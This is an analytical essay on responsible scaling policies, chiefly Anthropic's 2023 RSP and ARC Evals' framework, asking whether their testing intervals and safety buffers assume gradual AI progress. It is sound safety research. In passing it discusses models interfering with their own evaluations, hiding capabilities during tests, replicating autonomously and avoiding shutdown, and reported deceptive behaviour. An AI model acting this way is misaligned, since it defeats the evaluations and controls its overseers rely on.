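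Christiano wrote that managing risks seemed extremely difficult even after they appear, and that almost all the risk comes from failing to do so. His estimate of a tenfold reduction in risk assumed international regulation, because he didn't think voluntary policies could replace it. He also accepted that a tenfold reduction leaves a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably object to calling a 1% chance of extinction "responsible".

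Christiano was more confident about Anthropic's policy, which listed concrete test results that would move the company to ASL-3, the safety level at which it promised much stronger security. He put the probability that this threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%".

This agrees with his forecasts about takeoff. He at one point put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his test of world output, at 40 to 50%, but gave less than 10% to AI that "teleports" from negligible to overwhelming. A developer could get a warning in many takeoffs that count as fast by his test, but not in a teleport. Someone could therefore think a fast takeoff about as likely as not and still have faith in a policy of testing. The chance he gave to a teleport is about the same as the chance he left for Anthropic's threshold to trigger too late, but the two numbers measure different things,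 so the match may be a coincidence.

In the October post, he suggested that governments might limit how quickly the effective training compute of frontier models grows, to provide "a smoother ramp for society to adapt to AI" and to limit surprises. He also had doubts about a pause on large training runs in the West alone. If chip production continued, developers would have more hardware after the pause and could catch up faster. A critic in the comments, who thought scaling policies were a way for companies to look safe, disputed this last argument. The critic cited forecasting research by AI Impacts, which the critic said had found no historical analogues for such a build-up of unused hardware.

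Christiano's ordering of dangers also explains why ARC Evals was interested in autonomous replication. In a comment, he wrote that he had advocated it as a benchmark because it is probably easier than almost anything catastrophic, such as superhuman weapons research, organising a coup or setting off an intelligence explosion. He argued that once a model can replicate autonomously, there is a meaningful probability of catastrophe unless the developer has much more comprehensive tests in place. He was a little nervous about using it as a leading example of a danger, because he thought most people would find it improbable and rather like science fiction.

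### An early warning for automated research

In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what a developer should do when it is one generation away from a human-level model that could set off an intelligence explosion. Christiano was unsure how a policy should treat the ability to automate AI research. A policy could treat that ability as dangerous in itself and rule out even working with such a model. It could also focus on harms such as bioterrorism and cybercrime, but require stronger precautions against them because progress might soon become very rapid.

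He thought developers could put off the choice for now. The abilities an AI needs to cause various harms overlap a lot with those it needs to speed up machine learning research, so one early warning sign could cover both. His example was the test in Anthropic's policy of how well a model works autonomously in the lab. He expected a model to pass it before AI massively accelerated research and before most potential catastrophic harms.

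Christiano made this argument about self-improvement in his 2018 essay, and Yudkowsky replied that the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement might be only an hour. Christiano didn't tell Patel how long he expected the gap to be, but he did say that AI development would be very fast by default, a matter of years. Postponing the choice makes sense only if there is enough time to make it between the warning and the acceleration.

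Christiano also discussed with Patel how long tests would remain informative. A developer can collect real situations from a model's everyday use, build similar ones in the laboratory, and train the model to tell them apart. If it can't, its good behaviour in the laboratory is some evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Christiano thought developers might be able to build situations the model can't distinguish from real ones now, but that this would probably become impossible at some level of capability, perhaps human level and perhaps beyond. Developers would then have to understand what the model is paying attention to, which would probably require new science. Even if capabilities grew as smoothly as he expected, a kind of test that had worked at every earlier stage could stop working.

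### A policy for both the worried and the unworried

So the founder of ARC Evals' parent organisation did hold the gradual premise, and he connected it to scaling policies in writing. The post itself gives less support to the claim that RSPs originated in that premise. ARC Evals recommended RSPs as desirable "under both high and low estimates of risk". It wanted to appeal both to people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and want a moratorium, and to people who think it is too early to worry and that developers need to build more advanced systems to understand the threat. The post argues that developers who use tests to decide whether to scale will stop if dangerous capabilities appear and continue if the worries were overblown. It doesn't mention takeoff or forecast how smoothly AI will improve.

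The other benefits it listed don't depend on takeoff either. A developer that writes an RSP has to decide which protective measures are most urgent. Developers also get practice with tests and limits before governments write binding rules. ARC Evals hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and that third parties would then compare and criticise the policies. It also hoped that regulators could eventually draw on practices already tested in the field and hire the people who had carried them out.

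The policy's broad appeal depends on gradual progress, an assumption that ARC Evals leaves unstated. The policy does partly avoid the need for a theory of progress, which is how its designers presented it. But the two groups ARC Evals had in mind disagree about how dangerous AI is and how soon it will be dangerous, not about whether it will arrive in steps. Someone who expects a sudden jump belongs with the worried, yet has little reason to be satisfied, because the tests would show nothing alarming until it was too late. ARC Evals did add the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!", but even a perfectly accurate test can't find a warning sign that never occurs. This suggests that ARC Evals took gradual progress for granted, but doesn't show that it got the premise from the forecasters.

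### Would the tests give a warning in time?

Readers noticed the assumption within weeks. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023), the main defence of RSPs, was published on 14 October. Evan Hubinger was a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy and had earlier spent three years at MIRI. He called the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling" and argued that it was a better demand than a general pause, because a pause must end at some point and an RSP contains the conditions for ending it.

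Hubinger's defence relied on distinguishing two kinds of test. Capabilities evaluations test whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself to another computer, while safety evaluations test whether it would try. He thought that, with fine-tuning and a lot of careful engineering, developers could already do capabilities evaluations reliably, but that nobody yet knew how to do safety evaluations for a model that might be able to take over. In his success story, developers rely almost entirely on capabilities evaluations while models are weak, and governments then make responsible scaling policies compulsory. By the time models could be capable of takeover, either researchers have learned to understand what goes on inside them or developers can't scale any further.

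A commenter on Hubinger's post summed up Anthropic's policy as an outline of what an RSP could be: "run evals, have safety buffer, assume continuity, etc". The remark was friendly, and it shows that at least one reader in 2023 saw continuity as part of the design. Another commenter worried that RSPs "bake in" the assumptions that near-term scaling poses a trivial risk of extinction, and that for a substantial period models will be strong enough to trigger the tests but not strong enough to destroy humanity. One reply was that a substantial risk from the next model generation would be very surprising. The critic shared this intuition but didn't trust it enough to put the risk below 1%, equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths, for each tenfold increase in compute.

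Besides continuity, Hubinger assumed that most dangerous capabilities should be highly correlated. He therefore thought it hardly mattered which ones a developer measured, so the developer could choose those that policymakers find most convincing. He added that developers can check the correlation and change course if it turns out to be low. If he is right, a test of autonomous replication also gives warning about skills that nobody tests. But if AI is as uneven as Davidson expected, a model could become dangerous at one thing while its scores on another still looked reassuring.

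*What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2023) comes closest to putting numbers on the question. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained that RSPs make it sound as if people know very well when AI becomes dangerous. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought they knew reasonably well. He imagined scaling up by a quarter of a GPT generation at a time, and believed one could design a test that would first indicate danger while the chance of doom was still below 1%. If the 300-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 counts as a generation, a quarter of one is a factor of about four. That is close to the interval Anthropic chose, though some of the policy's supporters were open to the criticism that this interval was too wide.

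Habryka accepted something like this for systems that nobody had tuned to pass the test, but he worried about what would happen once billions of dollars depended on the result. Greenblatt agreed that tests for when it is safe to move forward are very tricky. He claimed only that developers could build decent tests to show that a model has not yet reached a dangerous level. He also saw a big problem in AIs interfering with their own evaluations, but thought developers could mostly deal with it by checking whether a model is capable of interfering. This again assumes that a weak form comes first, in this case an AI that can cheat slightly but can't yet hide that ability. Greenblatt later wrote that he had become more cynical, and that companies were unlikely to commit in advance to specific tests that nobody could game.

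### Risk management and the speed of change

Siméon Campos, who had been working on AI standards and studying safety in other dangerous industries, criticised the policies on different grounds. His *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) argued that risk management should start from the amount of risk that is acceptable. American reactor designs, for instance, must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. RSPs instead start from capabilities. One of ARC Evals' sample limits was a model that makes most people with any life sciences degree about as effective at developing a bioweapon as people with specialised PhDs are without it. Campos asked why the cut-off was "most" and whether 10% would be fine, and he thought nobody could answer without a figure for the risk.

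He also stressed that accidents can come as a surprise. Engineers at Chernobyl had not thought the accident was possible, and at Fukushima everything went wrong at once. In his view, a policy that tests for a few known symptoms of danger, without searching systematically for others, would probably miss something similar. He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, given how well people could measure capabilities at the time. He got answers above 1% and as high as 5%. Christiano's "well over 90%" is compatible with a risk of a few per cent, so the two sides may have disagreed less about the size of the risk than about whether it was tolerable.

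Campos also objected to ARC Evals' graph, because it came without any argument that dangerous capabilities and protections would develop that way. He wrote that many people in the field didn't expect them to, and he thought language models would reach a level of risk nobody could manage in the foreseeable future. He also criticized the exception that lets a developer keep scaling because its rivals are worse, which he called the "white knight clause". He said it kills the commitment, since every company thinks it is one of the good ones.

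Defenders of RSPs said that the first versions were weak but would improve. Campos knew of fields, such as aviation, where that had happened, but it had taken decades and many crashes. He wanted evidence that it could happen within five years, and if RSPs relied on long timelines, he wanted their authors to say so explicitly.

One defender, apparently Hubinger, replied that this was the real disagreement and that Campos had given it only one small paragraph. In the defender's view, Campos must believe in "extremely short timelines / fast takeoff", which would leave no further chance to revise the rules. The defender thought this pretty unlikely and expected new opportunities for legislation to arise in rapid succession as AI's economic impact grew. This reply conflates timelines with takeoff, though a takeoff could start soon and still be gradual. Its prediction is very close to Christiano's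 slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the economy well before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If Yudkowsky is right and the economy stays on trend until an AI kills everybody, economic growth will not prompt any new laws.

### Unknown unknowns

Some critics accepted that weaker forms of known dangers would come first, but worried more about dangers nobody had thought of. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that testing for every problem anyone can name is not enough. In the commenter's view, developers also need strong evidence that no unforeseen problem will cause a catastrophe, and should pause until they can estimate the chance of one. Another commenter feared that the pressure for concrete proposals would lead people to study whatever is easiest to measure and eventually forget about everything else.

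Hubinger agreed that this was a problem. He proposed a future evaluation in which the developer has to prove that it understands its model well enough to notice any problem that other tests might miss. He didn't claim that anyone knew how to build one, but said that every current account of how AI could go well has to assume a solution to some unsolved problem. He thought it unfair to criticise his account for this without offering an alternative. One reply was that criticising an unstated assumption usefully makes it visible, and that asking critics for concrete alternatives makes such criticism harder to find.

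A commenter on Christiano's October post raised the same objection. Christiano replied that unknown unknowns are "a totally valid basis for concern", but that critics can't shift the burden of proof just by declaring it shifted. To get a developer to stop, they would have to explain to governments and developers why an unforeseen danger might cause a catastrophe. He preferred RSPs to vague assurances because outsiders can examine a specific promise and argue that it would take effect too late. He also conceded a small but non-negligible risk before models reach Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold. If it were up to him, he would lower the threshold or require stricter protections for any system bigger than LLaMA, Meta's language model from earlier that year.

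In the interview he gave a better reason not to worry too much about unforeseen dangers at first. The harms people could cause with early AI will probably not be completely unlike those they could cause with other tools, so a list based on human misuse covers most of them. Eventually, he said, AI would make possible totally different ways of killing a billion people, and the list would stop working. This argument also depends on gradual progress. If AI went quickly from assisting humans to inventing its own weapons, the list would work for only a very short time.

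### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, helped develop these ideas in 2023 and spent the next year privately encouraging companies to adopt them. He described them publicly in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific protections ready for any model with a specific dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if those protections aren't ready. Karnofsky called such a capability a tripwire. His main example was a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he later proposed six capabilities that could deserve such preparation.

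He was more explicit than ARC Evals about how a test relates to the danger. The ideal experiment would give determined people without relevant expertise some basic equipment and the AI, then see whether they could make and release a weapon more often than a group without the AI. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers could instead set participants equally hard laboratory tasks that use a harmless germ, although this is slow and expensive. They could also let participants consult a human expert over a messaging app, as a stand-in for a future AI, and use the transcripts to write quicker tests. Most developers in 2024 simply asked the model questions about biology and chemistry.

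The simple tests are useful because they are easier than the real task. If a model does worse on the questions than a person without a state-of-the-art language model, it is unlikely to replace an expert adviser on weapons. This inference requires only that the dangerous task includes the easy one, so it holds even if progress is not gradual. The developer needs gradual progress only to estimate how long the model's successors will remain safe by the same test.

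Karnofsky proposed that developers leave a "buffer", so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest a model is relatively near the tripwire, before it has clearly reached it. In his example, this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs. A buffer is useful only if the next model can't jump past it, so this part of the proposal also assumes gradual progress. But he began the paper by warning that the coming years could see "fast and hard-to-predict changes in AI capabilities", which suggests that his case does not rest on a forecast of smooth progress. He also hoped companies would use the commitments to plan, by predicting when their models would reach a tripwire and hiring enough people to have the protections ready by then.

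Like ARC Evals, he presented the idea as a compromise. People who think a dangerous capability is imminent can expect important protections soon, while people who think it is distant or will never come can expect the commitment to involve little more than some tests. He said explicitly that adopting it doesn't require agreement about whether the major risks are imminent.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the same framework, raises doubts about the response, which Christiano thought was the hardest part. It imagines a commitment that someone might have written in 2020, under which developers would pause if an AI behaved deceptively, broke out of containment in a toy example or acted to some degree as an agent. The post argues that such signs have since appeared, and that developers should now do whatever they would have promised in 2020. If that is right, the weaker forms did come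 first and people did notice them, but the post objects that nobody had promised to stop.

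## Anthropic's first policy, read clause by clause

ARC Evals (now METR) wanted developers to keep their protections ahead of their models' dangerous capabilities and to catch warning signs promptly, but it did not specify in its post how promptly. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, gave numbers for the interval between tests and for a safety buffer (Anthropic, 2023). These numbers are the best evidence of how smooth the designers expected progress to be.

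The policy covers only catastrophic risks. By these, Anthropic meant cases where an AI model directly causes devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and where the devastation would not have happened without the model.

### The four levels

Anthropic sorts models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a system loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Strictly, an ASL is a set of protective measures, but people also call a model "ASL-3" if it is dangerous enough to need ASL-3 measures.

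- **ASL-1:** The model obviously poses no risk of catastrophe. Examples are a language model from 2018 and a program that only plays chess.
- **ASL-2:** The model shows early signs of dangerous capabilities but isn't yet likely to cause a catastrophe. It might give information about bioweapons that a search engine couldn't find, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here, and thought other leading models of the time probably belonged here too.
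- **ASL-3:** The model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or it has a low-level ability to act autonomously.
- **ASL-4:** Anthropic left this level undefined but offered a guess. The model might be the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, or be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Its weights might also give a massive boost to a malicious AI developer.

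A model counts as ASL-3 if it already has the relevant capabilities, or if someone could bring them out with further work costing less than 1% of what the original training cost. Anthropic thought that anyone with the weights could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals for less than that, so teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't lower its level.

Each level has two kinds of protection. Containment measures deal with the danger of merely possessing a model, mainly that someone might steal it. At ASL-3, Anthropic promised security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. Deployment measures deal with the danger from the model's use. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have world-class experts spend at least dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying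 to get seriously harmful help from it, and would release the model only if the experts failed.

The levels make sense only if dangerous capabilities arrive by degrees. ASL-2 is a useful category because Anthropic expected a capability to show early signs before it was good enough to hurt anyone. Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 models would be better than the best humans in some key areas but not all, and that concerted human resistance could still defeat them in the long run. It suggested that AI without these limits, or AI that could fully automate scientific research, might belong to higher levels. If, as Yudkowsky expected, a single core of generality opens many domains at once, there might never be a model that fits ASL-4.

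### Defining ASL-4 before training ASL-3

Anthropic thought that definitions of the higher levels written in 2023 would soon be out of date. It therefore defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, the tests for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. The ASL-4 tests are due when a model triggers the ASL-3 tests, because Anthropic promised not to continue training beyond that point until the ASL-4 tests existed. It admitted that this approach involved some "building the airplane while flying it".

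This rule works only if there is time between reaching one level and the next. If a single training run took a model past both the ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds before the next round of tests, Anthropic would have an ASL-4 model without a definition of ASL-4, tests for it, or agreed protections.

The protections would also take much longer to build than the definition would to write. Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 security would have to make stealing the model prohibitively costly for a state, even one helped by many employees and the model itself. It thought this would probably require new research and "multiple years of advance planning". But it expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant within perhaps a year or two. If ASL-4 models became possible soon after that, the company would have to either start planning for them long before it was obliged to define them, or stop and wait for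 the protections.

Anthropic may stop and wait, since the policy is a promise to do exactly that. The rule therefore doesn't require a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, only that the levels be far enough apart in effective compute for Anthropic to notice the lower one and stop before reaching the higher one. A pause can lengthen the time between two levels only if there is a gap between them in which to stop.

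Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, gives another reason for separate levels. The company planned to use the most powerful models of one level to develop safety features for the next. This requires models that are good enough to help with safety research but not so dangerous that they need the protections they are helping to build. The policy had warned that the next generation of models might reach ASL-3, but the statement describes ASL-4 as "too far from present systems" to define, so Anthropic apparently expected quite a long gap between the two levels.

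### The promise to pause

Anthropic committed to pausing scaling, delaying the deployment of new models, or both, whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. It would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and customers would keep the models they already had. It could loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments.

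Anthropic's announcement said that the levels "implicitly" require a temporary pause, which gives the company an incentive to solve safety problems so that it can continue scaling. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post that reproduces the announcement, later called such statements misleading in practice. The commenter said that Anthropic has to pause only until it changes the policy, and that it had not yet made any commitments for ASL-4, the level at which risks to human survival become plausible. Changes did need approval from Anthropic's board, after consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. The objection is still serious, and it would apply even if AI progressed smoothly, because an early warning would not help if the company responded by rewriting the rule.

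### The Evaluation Protocol

Companies train models in discrete sizes, and a serious test takes time because the testers usually have to fine-tune the model first. Anthropic therefore saw a risk of overshooting a level that it meant to stop short of. Its Evaluation Protocol contains three main rules for avoiding this:

- Anthropic tests its models for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold (4x) increase in effective compute, even if that happens in the middle of a training run.
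- It also tests them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning, tools and similar techniques.
- It designs the tests to trigger at slightly lower capabilities than the ones it is worried about. It aimed for a safety buffer of 6x.

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It would estimate this from how capabilities scale, for example from the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. Suppose a new model uses twice as much compute as the last one but predicts text as well as a model trained with the old techniques on eight times as much. Its effective compute has risen eightfold, so a test would have come due during training.

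If a test triggers and the protections for the next level are ready, Anthropic activates them and continues training. If they aren't ready, it pauses training and investigates. If the investigation shows that the test was too cautious, with a buffer greater than 6x, and that the model is not close to the next level, Anthropic writes new tests and updates the policy before it resumes. If the model is close, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.

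Under the protocol, if a model has already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would meet to decide whether to delete them. Anthropic would then investigate what went wrong and change the policy, perhaps to require more frequent testing.

### Why the buffer must be larger than the interval

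Suppose a model becomes dangerous at effective compute C, and the test triggers at C/B, where B is the size of the buffer. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just before it reaches C/B and the test doesn't trigger. The next test comes after a 4x increase, when the effective compute is almost

4 × C/B = 4C/B

This is less than C only if B is greater than 4. If B were 4, the model's effective compute would already be at C when Anthropic got its first warning, and if B were 3, it would be a third above C. Anthropic's B is 6, so in the worst case the warning comes at two thirds of C, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model is dangerous.

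The calculation doesn't depend on the value of C, so Anthropic could have no idea when danger would arrive and still be sure of a warning, provided the buffer really was 6x.

Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval "so model training can continue safely while evaluations take place". The buffer is 1.5 times the interval, and that margin determines how long the testers have. If the last finished model used one unit of effective compute and the next run will use 100 units at a rate of one a day, tests fall due on days 4, 16 and 64. If the worst case occurs on day 16, effective compute reaches the dangerous level on day 24, so the testers have eight days to finish and stop the run. If it occurs on day 4, they have two days.

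The buffer also has to cover other errors. A model halfway through training may do badly on a test because it hasn't had all its fine-tuning yet, and Anthropic counted on the buffer to help with that. It also relied on the buffer in case testers had failed to bring out the full abilities of a model already on sale. If that happened, Anthropic would stop supplying the model to new customers, but it thought it would rarely need to withdraw it from existing ones. In the worst case, the same factor of 1.5 has to cover all of these errors at once.

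For higher levels, Anthropic suggested it might test after every 2x increase. With a 6x buffer, the warning would then come at a third of C in the worst case, leaving a 3x margin.

### What a jump does to the margin

Now suppose that between two tests something, such as a better way of prompting the model or a skill that appears abruptly, makes the model as dangerous as one with J times its effective compute. In the worst case the next test happens at the equivalent of 4JC/B, and with B = 6 this is less than C only if J is less than 1.5.

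The worst case requires unlucky timing of the previous test, so the table below also gives the chance that the model is already dangerous at the next test. This chance is calculated by assuming that the jump comes in the interval between tests when the model would have crossed the trigger anyway, and that the crossing is equally likely at any point in that interval, measured in doublings of effective compute.

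| Size of jump (J) | Worst-case position at the next test | Chance that the model is already dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | 0.67C | 0% |
| 1.5x | C | 0% |
| 2x | 1.33C | 21% |
| 3x | 2C | 50% |
| 6x | 4C | 100% |

These jumps are far too small to appear in AI Impacts' survey. A 9x jump would use up the whole buffer, but it is only one year's progress if effective compute grows ninefold a year.

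Jumps of this size may not be rare in AI. In the OpenAI result that Davidson cited, extra computation after training improved performance on mathematics problems as much as making the model 30 times larger. That is five times Anthropic's buffer, though the result covered only mathematics. Anthropic partly guarded against such jumps by requiring testers to use the best known techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and the tests every three months should pick up new techniques. But a technique discovered just after a test could go unexamined for up to three months.

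Anthropic's rule about locking down the weights shows it thought an overshoot could happen. But its response, to investigate and test more often, depends on the company surviving the mistake. At ASL-3 this is fairly plausible. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to persist in the real world or overcome even simple security measures, so the main danger would be theft from a company whose security was designed for ASL-2. At ASL-4, Anthropic guessed that a model might be able to replicate and avoid shutdown, so locking down the weights could come too late.

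The containment half of the policy depends on gradual progress much more than the deployment half does. If a model unexpectedly became able to help make a bioweapon, a good test before release would still detect this, even if no earlier model had shown any sign of it, and Anthropic could decline to release the model. Anthropic needs an earlier sign only to guard against the dangers of training and possessing a model.

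### From compute to months

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a 4x step takes 12 × ln 4 ÷ ln g months. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, effective compute grows 9x and the step takes about 7.6 months. At 81x a year it takes about 3.8 months, half as long, because 81 is 9 squared.

Anthropic's leaders gave growth rates close to the lower figure. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that available computation was growing 8x a year and that this growth was unlikely to slow down in the next few years. Jared Kaplan, another of its founders, gave 10x a year for the computation going into the largest models in *Jared Kaplan statement*, on US senator Chuck Schumer's website. Both figures leave out better algorithms, so effective compute would have been growing faster.

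| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a 4x step | Time to use up the factor of 1.5 | Growth in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 8.0 months | 2.3 months | 1.7x |
| 9x | 7.6 months | 2.2 months | 1.7x |
| 10x | 7.2 months | 2.1 months | 1.8x |
| 81x | 3.8 months | 1.1 months | 3x |

At all these rates, the three-monthly test comes before the 4x test, because effective compute would have to grow 256x a year to increase 4x in three months. If Anthropic actually tested everything it was training every three months, the worst-case warning at 81x a year would come at half of C instead of two thirds.

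But effective compute stays roughly level between training runs, apart from improvements to existing models, and climbs steeply during a run. In the imaginary run of 100 units in 100 days, the 4x rule requires three tests and the calendar rule only one. The 4x rule therefore matters most when a developer makes a big leap in scale, for example through the single large purchase of chips that Davidson considered.

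Anthropic later extended the calendar interval to six months but kept the 4x interval. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company as explaining that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones.

### The autonomy test

Anthropic published a provisional test of autonomous capabilities with five tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. They include adding a feature to an open-source program and carrying out simple attacks on deliberately vulnerable practice machines. The model gets ten attempts at each task, with a budget of around $1,000 of computation per attempt, and passes the task if it succeeds once. The ASL-3 warning triggers if the model passes at least half the tasks, meaning three or more.

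Anthropic counted a single success in ten attempts because it expected a developer could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. This makes the test quite sensitive. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a model that succeeds 2% of the time will trigger the warning in about 5% of evaluations. That rises to about a third of evaluations for a model that succeeds 5% of the time, and about three quarters for one that succeeds 10% of the time.

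Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the 50% threshold to provide the safety buffer. But the threshold is a share of tasks passed, while the buffer is an amount of effective compute. To confirm that the test triggers 6x early, someone would have to know how quickly success on these tasks rises with effective compute and how much effective compute a model needs to survive on its own in the real world. In 2023 nobody had seen a model that could do that, so no one could check the 6x figure that Anthropic "aimed" for.

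The policy is also inconsistent about what the 50% score means. The main text defines autonomous ASL-3 capability as a 50% success rate on the tasks, while the appendix treats the same score as a cautious warning set below the danger level. Under the main text's definition, a model that triggers the warning has already reached ASL-3, which leaves no buffer. Anthropic probably considered real-world replication the actual danger, since it describes the tasks as simpler precursors to that.

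The tests for misuse were less developed. Anthropic planned to work with experts to identify who might attempt an attack and how, then which abilities would make the attack much more likely to succeed. It would look for measurable signs that a model had such an ability or "will provide this capability upon further scaling". Looking for signs of a future ability relies directly on continuity, because it assumes that a model's performance at one size is evidence of what a larger model will do. Anthropic acknowledged fundamental disagreements about every stage of the work, including how to run the tests.

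### Whether 4x is too wide

Anthropic gave no reason in the policy for choosing 4x. Soon afterwards a commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, who had helped draft the methods for bringing out a model's abilities, listed criticisms they would be especially excited to see. One was that 4x intervals are too large and "we could blow past the intended capability limits". The commenter also estimated a chance of maybe 1 in 1,000 that the right tools and fine-tuning could overcome the key limitations of existing AI agents. Abilities would then jump without a new training run, so the 4x rule would not detect the change, though the three-monthly tests might.

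Whether a testing interval is safe depends on the size of the buffer. If Anthropic's buffer is 6x, a 4x interval is safe as long as there is no jump. If the tests trigger at half the dangerous level, even a 2x interval leaves no margin. OpenAI chose the 2x interval. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi quotes its commitment to evaluate its frontier models at every 2x increase in effective compute during training runs. A 2x interval requires twice as many tests as a 4x interval, but it would double Anthropic's worst-case margin from 1.5 to 3. Zvi worried about OpenAI's general approach of learning from successive releases. He thought its biggest danger was failing to foresee what comes next when something discontinuous happens.

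*Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* (October 2023) made a broader version of the objection. Vaniver said the policy's core assumption was that people can either predict a model's capabilities or discover them through testing before deployment. Testing can prove that a capability is present but not that it is absent. He thought capabilities might appear suddenly at an unknown time, and was not yet convinced that Anthropic was scaling slowly enough to handle this.

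One reader replied that safety buffers were a good solution, since more sensitive tests can make testers almost certain to notice a capability in time. The reader saw this as an engineering problem, not a flaw in the core assumption. This is a good answer if a capability develops gradually, because a more sensitive test makes B larger, but not if the capability goes from nothing to dangerous within one step.

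Vaniver accepted that buffers help but pointed out that they leave Anthropic with a difficult decision. If its researchers saw a 10% chance that the next 4x step would trigger the ASL-3 tests, the company would have to choose between going ahead with ASL-2 security and first spending money on ASL-3 security that it might not need yet. He preferred that a laboratory have ASL-3 security before training any model that might turn out to be ASL-3. The policy required Anthropic to forecast a model's capabilities before every training run, including the likelihood that it would reach the next level. These forecasts only informed its executives and board, so a 10% forecast would not have obliged the company to act.

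He also worried that the approach might work for the move from ASL-2 to ASL-3, convince everyone that the system was sound, and then fail at the move to ASL-4. Anthropic had raised part of this problem itself, warning of two difficulties that smooth progress does not help with: an ASL-4 model might be aware enough to hide its capabilities during some tests, and people might be unable to predict what a large collection of models could do together.

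### What Anthropic did not claim to know

Anthropic wrote that it was "unclear how much scale-up would be required" before a model presented a significant risk of catastrophe, but that its results with Claude 2 and similar models suggested "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify". It gave this as its reason for committing to regular tests.

So the stated case for testing rests on uncertainty about the future and doesn't mention a smooth trend. Amodei made the same argument at the summit, saying that the general trend of rapid improvement is predictable but that it is very difficult to predict when AI will acquire specific skills, including dangerous ones such as constructing biological weapons. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of "spontaneously sprouting a new (and dangerous) power", such as accelerating to supersonic speeds.

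Taken literally, the comparison describes sudden jumps, with no weak rocket engine appearing on the car first, so a 6x buffer would be of little use. But the policy assumes that weak versions of dangerous skills do come first, and Amodei told the summit that the threats were still "relatively limited given today's systems". The two positions are consistent if he meant that nobody can predict when a skill will start to emerge, but that once it does, it will take more than one 4x step to become dangerous. Neither the remarks nor the policy gives evidence for the claim about 4x steps.

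Anthropic also had its own reasons to expect smooth progress overall. Kaplan wrote that several of the company's founders had worked out scaling laws in 2019, showing that developers can make AI smarter in a predictable way by training larger models on more data. The policy applies the same idea when it estimates effective compute from a model's loss, so Anthropic did not need Christiano's essay or Davidson's model to choose its unit of measurement. But a scaling law forecasts how well a larger model will predict text, and Anthropic still had to guess how good those predictions must be before the model can help someone build a weapon.

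## Who and what the 2023 documents credit

Anthropic's unit of measurement came from its founders' own research on scaling, so the company could have written much of its policy without reading about takeoff. The acknowledgements, footnotes and links in the two 2023 documents are more direct evidence of what the writers had in mind. ARC Evals and Anthropic both credit one of the main forecasters by name for designing the policies, but neither mentions his forecasts.

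### The acknowledgements

At the end of its post, METR (then ARC Evals) says it is indebted to many people who had worked on similar ideas. It thanks Paul Christiano for "much of the intellectual content and design" of what it thinks of as RSPs. It also thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter, who has since worked on policy at METR, for help with framing and language.

Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of both the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing and emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. It thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice and collaboration. It had also consulted Christiano and ARC Evals on its tests of autonomy.

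The credits show that the idea came from the nonprofit ARC Evals, although Anthropic published a week earlier. The Alignment Forum's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a one-line entry from that October, also attributes the proposal to ARC Evals and describes Anthropic's policy as one version of it.

It is therefore fairly certain that Christiano designed much of the framework behind both documents. This doesn't show why he did so, since someone can write an essay on forecasting and later design a safety policy for largely unrelated reasons. A text from before September 2023 in which Christiano argues from his views on takeoff to the value of testing would be better evidence of his reasons, and one existing text comes close to that.

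### Christiano's argument for publishing test results

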